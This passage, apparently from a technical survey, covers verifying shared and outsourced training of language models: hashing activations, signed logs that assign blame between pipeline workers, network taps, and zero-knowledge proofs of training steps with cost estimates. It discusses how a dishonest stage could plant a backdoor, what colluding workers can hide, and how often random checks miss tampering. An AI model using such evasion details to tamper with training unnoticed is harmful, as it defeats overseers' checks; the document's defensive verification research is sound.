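For Llama-3.1-8B, the extra time was 18% to 36%. Most of it usually went into hashing, which interrupts the GPU's other work. A pipeline with eight layers per stage would have fewer boundaries to hash. But smaller blocks make some tampering easier to catch, because the tampering affects more blocks. The group calculated that if a provider altered a fifth of the weights in a single step, checking 30% of Llama's blocks would have a 51% chance of catching it with four-layer blocks and a 76% chance with two-layer blocks.

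Committing to a hash of the weights at each step also helps against the single-stage backdoor of Ersoy and colleagues, because a checker can then pick a random step and test whether the new weights follow from the old weights and the averaged gradient. An attacker who adds the backdoor gradually has to pass this test many times. One who makes the change in a single step would probably escape if few steps are checked, but would risk a visible jump in the loss.

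In AFTUNE, one provider computes all the hashes and is responsible for any error. In a shared pipeline, the organiser also has to identify which worker caused an error.

### Who is to blame, the sender or the receiver?

Distributed-systems researchers worked out the basic method long before large neural networks. In *PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007), every computer in a network keeps a log of the messages it sends and receives. Another computer checks it by replaying the log with the correct software and comparing the resulting messages with the logged ones. As *CFT-Forensics* (2023) describes the exchange, the sender signs each message together with a hash of its log, and the receiver replies with a signed hash of its own. Neither can later deny the exchange or rewrite its log without leaving evidence.

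Applied to worker (2,1) sending h(2,1) to worker (3,1), the method would work like this:

1. Worker (2,1) sends the activation with a signed hash.
2. Worker (3,1) hashes the bytes that arrived. If the hashes match, it returns a signed receipt, and otherwise it asks for the activation again.
3. At the end of the step, each worker builds a Merkle tree over its weights and everything it sent and received, and gives the root to the organiser.
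4. The organiser picks some messages at random, and both workers reveal their entries for them.
5. A checker recomputes the sender's output from the input and weights to which the sender committed.

Rounding differences don't affect the comparison between neighbours, because both hash the same bytes. They matter only in the last step, where the checker needs either identical arithmetic or a tolerance. The possible findings are:

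| Finding | Worker at fault |
|---|---|
| The output that (2,1) committed to differs from the one it signed | (2,1) |
| The input that (3,1) committed to differs from the one in its receipt | (3,1) |
| Both committed to the same h(2,1), but it does not follow from the input and weights of (2,1) | (2,1) |
| h(2,1) is correct, but h(3,1) does not follow from it | (3,1) |
| The receipt is missing | unclear |

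A missing receipt does not prove what went wrong, because (2,1) may never have sent the activation, (3,1) may have refused to sign, or the link may have failed. Haeberlen and colleagues call a computer that does not acknowledge a message *suspected*, and the others can stop dealing with it until it acknowledges the message. A pipeline's organiser could deliver the message itself to find out which worker is refusing.

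PeerReview's logs hold a copy of every message. A middle-stage worker would have to store about 69 GB of sent and received data per step, so it could keep the data only until the organiser had checked that step. PeerReview also had the computers check one another. When they had to find every fault, traffic grew with the square of the number of computers, which limited the system to hundreds of machines. Random checks scaled much further. An organiser who runs trusted checkers can avoid most of the traffic between computers checking one another.

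### What colluding neighbours can hide

Suppose (2,1) and (3,1) are dishonest, while (1,1) and (4,1) are honest. The two attackers can commit to any message between them, but they cannot change the input they received, because (1,1) signed it, or the output they sent, because (4,1) holds a signed copy. If the output h(3,1) is wrong, at least one of their two calculations must be wrong, and a checker who repeats both will find the error.

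However, the attackers can choose which of them is blamed. They could put every error in the record of (2,1) and keep the record of (3,1) clean, so that (3,1) stays in the run when the organiser bans (2,1). Collusion also defeats any check that only compares the two neighbours' hashes, since the attackers' hashes will always match.

Some misconduct between (2,1) and (3,1) leaves no trace. For example, if (2,1) sends nothing and (3,1) secretly does the work of both stages, the records look normal. Haeberlen and colleagues argue that a fault no honest participant can observe has little practical importance, and in this case the model is unharmed.

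In a data centre, an independent device could keep a third record that the workers do not control. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) sketches tamper-evident network taps that would log random samples of what each AI chip or server sends and receives. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a device that hashes the traffic entering and leaving a cluster, and suggests additional taps on the internal network to capture tensors. Volunteers control their own connections, so taps at their end of the link are not an option.

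### Which parts exist

Researchers have built the components separately, but none of these systems makes pipeline workers with different owners commit to every message they send and receive. The closest data-parallel design is in *Towards an Accountable and Reproducible Federated Learning* (2022), where the central server signs and logs what it sends to each participant, and each participant signs and logs what it receives.

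| Component | Built by | What a shared pipeline would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Signed records from sender and receiver | Haeberlen and colleagues, for file storage, email and multicast | a way to handle rounding and much larger messages |
| Hashes of activations and gradients between layers | Jin and colleagues, for a single provider | separate commitments from each worker |
| Disputes narrowed to one operation | Arun and colleagues, for single GPUs; Yao and colleagues, for trained models | disputes that span several workers |
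| Sketches of the weights at every step | Liu and Sharma, for data and tensor parallelism | an attesting program or trusted checker for each stage |

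## Can a mathematical proof replace recomputation?

A proof can convince someone who lacks the hardware to repeat a training step or isn't allowed to see the data and weights. For anyone who can repeat the step, doing so takes far less computation than proving it. One of the fastest systems of 2026 takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove a computation as to perform it, and it only works for models that have already been trained. A design from June 2026 would limit the trainer's overhead to an estimated 2% to 10% by proving small random samples of a run, but nobody has built it yet.

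### What a proof establishes

A proof of a training step shows that a statement such as "these new weights follow from those old weights and that data under the agreed procedure" is true. The *prover* makes the proof and the *verifier* checks it. A *succinct* proof is much shorter than the computation and quicker to check. A *zero-knowledge* proof reveals nothing except that the statement is true, so it can hide the weights and the data. A proof can have either property without the other.

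Unlike a commitment, a proof shows that a claim is true. It relies only on standard cryptographic assumptions, not on an honest majority or a trusted chip maker. But it covers only the statement being proved, so to stop the single-stage backdoor of Ersoy and colleagues, that statement must also fix the starting weights and link each step to the one before.

### How a training step becomes equations

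The prover first commits to the weights, activations and gradients using a *polynomial commitment*, which treats a table of numbers as a formula that also has values between and beyond the entries. The prover can later reveal the formula's value at a single point, with a short proof that this value matches the commitment.

Take the earlier product of A = [1 2; 3 4] and B = [5 6; 7 8], which is C = [19 22; 43 50]. The formula for C is

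C(u,v) = 19(1−u)(1−v) + 22(1−u)v + 43u(1−v) + 50uv.

Setting u and v to 0 or 1 picks out one entry. The check works like this:

1. The verifier draws u = 2 and v = 3 at random, and the prover reveals C(2,3) = 100.
2. The same choice combines the rows of A into (5, 6) and the columns of B into (8, 10). If C = AB, then 5 × 8 + 6 × 10 must also be 100.
3. The prover sends the formula g(w) = 40 + 18w + 2w², which gives these two products at w = 0 and w = 1. The verifier confirms that 40 + 60 = 100.
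4. The verifier draws w = 4 and calculates g(4) = 144. The prover reveals A(2,4) = 9 and B(4,3) = 16, and 9 × 16 is indeed 144.

The false matrix that passed the fixed checksums earlier gives 220 in step 1, so it fails. This method, the *sumcheck protocol*, halves the number of terms in each round, so a sum of 4,096 terms takes 12 rounds. Like Freivalds' check, it uses random numbers, but the verifier needs only a few values instead of three whole matrices.

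Real systems calculate modulo a large prime and usually derive the "random" numbers by hashing the prover's earlier messages, so no verifier has to be online. A cheating prover could keep trying new messages, as with spot checks, but each attempt has almost no chance of success. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) puts the error of one such system at 2^−103.

The backward pass consists mostly of matrix products, so the same protocol covers it. Functions such as softmax need a *lookup*, in which the prover shows that every input and output pair appears in a public table of correct pairs. To show that the list 2, 2, 5 contains only entries from the table 1, 2, 5, the prover counts how often it used each entry and shows that, for a random β,

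1/(β+2) + 1/(β+2) + 1/(β+5) = 0/(β+1) + 2/(β+2) + 1/(β+5).

ReLU, an older activation function that turns negative numbers into zero, is simpler to handle. The prover splits each input into its absolute value and a sign bit that is 1 for positive numbers. The output is the absolute value times the sign bit, and the backward pass multiplies the gradient by the same bit. In plain gradient descent, the update adds one more equation: new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient. AdamW's update also needs square roots and divisions.

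### Costs since 2023

Sun, Bai and colleagues (2023) introduced the ReLU method in *zkDL*. They knew of no earlier system that could prove training for networks with millions of weights. They saved time by proving similar operations from many layers and steps together. The number of weights alone does not predict proving time well. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kaizen, a system from 2024, took 882 seconds per step for an image classifier of about the same size.

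*zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system, since renamed VeriLoRA, that proves steps of LoRA fine-tuning on models with up to 13 billion weights. LoRA freezes the model and trains small added matrices. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, reran the system and found similar proving times, though Wang had also helped design it. For a seven-billion-weight model, a proof took about 11,100 times as long as the training step. In the rerun, checking the proofs took 40 to 47 seconds with 2,048 tokens, although Liao and colleagues had reported less than four.

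| Source | What the system proves | Model size | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues, 2023 | one update on 64 images | 10M | under 1 second |
| Liao and colleagues, 2025 | one LoRA update on one text | 13B | 249 seconds, plus 554 for commitments |
| Xia and colleagues, 2026 | the same, with 2,048 tokens | 7B and 13B | 253 and 327 seconds |
| Liang and colleagues, 2026 | a model's loss on 512 tokens | 13B | 131 seconds |
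| Solberg, 2026 | a forward pass for 4,096 tokens | 32B | 92.5 seconds |

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) reports only 17 to 31 seconds per LoRA step. But it does not state the model's size, as Xia and colleagues note, so the figure is hard to compare.

LoRA reduces the computation needed for proofs because the prover can commit to the frozen weights once and reuse that commitment. Ordinary training changes every weight at every step, so the prover would need a new commitment each time. Liang and colleagues needed 124 to 142 seconds to commit to each billion weights, which works out to about half an hour per step for a 13-billion-weight model.

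The last two systems in the table avoid the problem by not proving training. In Liang and colleagues' system, the trainer commits to a finished model, an auditor then chooses test texts, and the trainer proves the model's loss on them. A backdoored model with a normal loss would pass this test. They got 131 seconds by adding separate measurements for each type of operation, not by timing a complete run.

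Solberg's system, Sable, proves which text a model generated, and its proofs are not zero-knowledge. Solberg also describes FlashProve, a zero-knowledge system from Anthropic. On one H100, it proves the output of a 401-billion-weight mixture-of-experts model at about 111 tokens per second, though each token uses only 16 billion of those weights.

### Why proofs need exact arithmetic

The sumcheck protocol relies on rules of algebra that hold exactly for whole numbers modulo a prime but fail when a GPU rounds after each addition. Most systems therefore convert the model to whole numbers first.

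The prime also has to be large enough to keep different values distinct. Modulo 7, 2 and 9 are the same, so a prover could swap one for the other unnoticed. Sable uses a prime close to 2^31. A sum of 32,768 products of 8-bit numbers can reach 2^29, so Solberg had to prove a limit on the size of every intermediate result.

A company that serves a trained model can switch to the whole-number version, with some loss of quality. Solberg's version of Qwen2.5-32B has an 8.3% higher perplexity than the 16-bit original, and its most likely next token matches the original's at 86.3% of positions. In training, a proof about a whole-number copy would not show what the GPU computed. One solution is to train with exact sums, as CertiSum does for its 4-bit matrix products.

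The other is to prove each rounding as well, which is what Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose. They split every number into its sign, exponent and digits and estimate that each multiplication and addition then takes about 90 equations. Proving every one for a 405-billion-weight model and 2,048 tokens would take

405 billion × 2,048 × 3 × 90 ≈ 2.2 × 10^17 equations,

where the 3 covers the forward pass and the two halves of the backward pass. At the group's assumed rate of a million equations per second per GPU, 1,024 GPUs would need about seven years. (The group's own total is about 25 times higher.) They therefore prove only a random sample.

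### A design for auditing large training runs

The design is for a company that trains a large model and an outside auditor who may not see the model. It uses three kinds of records:

- **A training plan.** Before training, the company commits to the layers, number formats, order of additions, optimiser and order of the data, and to the dataset and starting weights. The plan itself stays private.
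- **Hashes of intermediate results.** At every step, the company publishes Merkle roots for six tensors in each layer: its input, queries, keys, values, attention output and final output.
- **Network records.** A device that the company does not control hashes the messages between machines.

Without the third record, every hash would come from the company, which could publish consistent hashes for a computation that never took place. The most independent source is a *network tap*, a passive device that the auditor owns and attaches to the link. An attested network card is easier to install, but the auditor must trust its firmware and manufacturer.

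Taps can also expose extra training. In a run that uses several machines, the machines exchange messages at every step, so an auditor can compare the number of exchanges with the number of declared steps.

### One challenge from start to finish

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues illustrate the method with a two-layer network on two machines. Machine 1 multiplies its input by its weights, applies ReLU and sends the activation to machine 2. With small numbers added, a challenge would go like this:

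1. The company has published its commitments, and the auditor has put a tap on the link.
2. During step 500, the company publishes the roots of machine 1's input, product and activation. The tap records its own root for the message to machine 2.
3. The auditor then picks step 500, machine 1 and one random entry of the product. The roots are already fixed, so the company cannot prepare for this choice.
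4. The company loads the weights it saved for that step and repeats the calculation. The input row is (2, 3), the weight column is (4, −1), and both the product and the activation are 5.
5. The company runs a public checking program that also produces a proof. The program confirms that the private plan matches its hash and that each number belongs to a published root. It then confirms that 2 × 4 + 3 × (−1) = 5, that ReLU leaves 5 unchanged, and that 5 appears in the right place in the recorded message.
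6. The auditor receives a proof of about 200 KB and compares the roots in it with the published ones and the tap's record.

The auditor never sees the numbers. If machine 1 had sent 9 instead of 5, the company could not match both the calculation and the tap's record.

A real challenge would sample 4,605 entries from a matrix. If at least 1% of the entries are wrong, the chance of missing them all is at most 0.99^4605, or about 10^−20. But if only one entry in 10,000 is wrong, a challenge misses the error 63% of the time. Freivalds' check would catch such sparse errors, but rounding prevents its use here. The group hopes to solve this with a newer form of sumcheck that tolerates small errors.

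### What the group measured and what it estimated

The figures below are for a 405-billion-weight model and a training budget of $100 million, unless the last column gives a different model.

| Item | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed order of additions | 1.6% to 8.2% | measured on a 7B model with 8 GPUs |
| Hashing during training | 0.5% to 1.5% | estimate for an optimised program; a simpler one adds 1.6% to 3.3% |
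| Saving the last 100 versions of the weights | 81 TB, under 0.1% | calculation |
| Total overhead for the trainer | about 2% to 10% | the three rows above |
| Proof of one step on 2,048 tokens | 7 hours on 1,024 GPUs, about $14,000 | estimate from equation counts |
| All proofs for 100,000 steps | $326,000, or 0.33% of the budget | estimate for one mix of challenges |
| Working prototype | about 36 months | forecast |

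The total leaves out the overhead of making sums repeatable under tensor parallelism, which models of this size usually need. The estimate for one step is also too low, because a step at this scale covers far more than 2,048 tokens and each weight's gradient is a sum over all of them.

The proofs add little overhead because they cover only a small part of the run. The proposed mix includes 10 complete steps, 600 challenges to one or six layers, and 10,000 challenges to single operations. If the company falsified one layer's update in one step, random challenges on this scale would have less than a 0.1% chance of finding it.

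### What the design does not cover

Taps record only traffic between machines, so there is no independent record of traffic between GPUs inside a server. The design also excludes reinforcement learning, runs spread over several data centres, and mixture-of-experts models, in which the path of each token depends on the data.

The network record needs more work because the communication software has no stable format for placing tensors in messages, and in a ring all-reduce the messages contain partial sums. Hashing is also too slow. A current BlueField-3 network card can hash about 10 GB per second, a fifth of what a 400-gigabit link carries. The group lists an open, verifiable tap that can keep up with such a link as an unsolved problem.

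The group expects roughly 100 to 1,000 silent hardware errors in a run of this size, and a proof cannot show whether an error was accidental or deliberate. The group considers the backward pass the greatest risk because nobody has yet proved one for a complete language model in the GPU's own floating-point arithmetic. A fundamental obstacle to doing so would force a redesign.

### Why another estimate is 500,000-fold

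According to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, Baker and colleagues put the overhead of zero-knowledge proofs for training at about 500,000-fold in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe their own overhead, 2% to 10%, as roughly five orders of magnitude lower. But the higher figure is for proving the training computation itself, while the lower one covers the preparations during training and leaves out the proofs, which the company makes only for sampled parts.

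A single proof still requires a lot of computation under the new design. An H100 that performs 400 trillion operations per second would need about 12 seconds to train the 405-billion-weight model on 2,048 tokens. The group estimates that the sampled proof would take 26 million GPU-seconds, about two million times as long.

The 500,000-fold figure looks too high for whole-number arithmetic, given the factors of 11,100 for LoRA and 41 to 50 for Sable's forward passes. Proving every training step would still be unaffordable, because even if a system could prove full training at Sable's ratio, the proofs for a $100 million run would cost $4 billion to $5 billion.

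### Who needs such proofs

Proofs are most useful to an outsider who cannot repeat the work. Sun and colleagues, for example, describe an AI company as the prover and a government agency as the verifier. The EU's AI Act sets a threshold of about 10^25 operations for its strictest rules on general-purpose models, but regulators rely on companies to report their own totals.

Checking a claim about total computation takes fewer proofs than checking every detail of a run. Suppose a company secretly trained on twice the data it declared. Half of its steps would use undeclared data, so checking the inputs of seven random steps would expose the company with probability 1 − 2^−7, or 99.2%. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that auditing such a claim would cost $15,000 to $25,000.

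Proofs are less useful for workers in a shared pipeline. The organiser already has the weights and can obtain the activations, so there is little to hide. Sable's proof for one sequence of 4,096 tokens takes 92.5 seconds to make and 19 seconds to check on one processor core, while a GPU of the same type could repeat the forward pass in about two seconds. The proof is also about 141 MB, twice the size of the activation in the eight-worker example.

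Proving is also too slow for the next stage to wait for a proof before continuing. At Sable's speed, a worker that holds a quarter of a 7.5-billion-weight model and handles 256 sequences per step would need about 23 minutes to prove the forward passes alone for each step. Sable's tests also used a professional graphics card and up to 188 GB of ordinary memory, more than most volunteers have.
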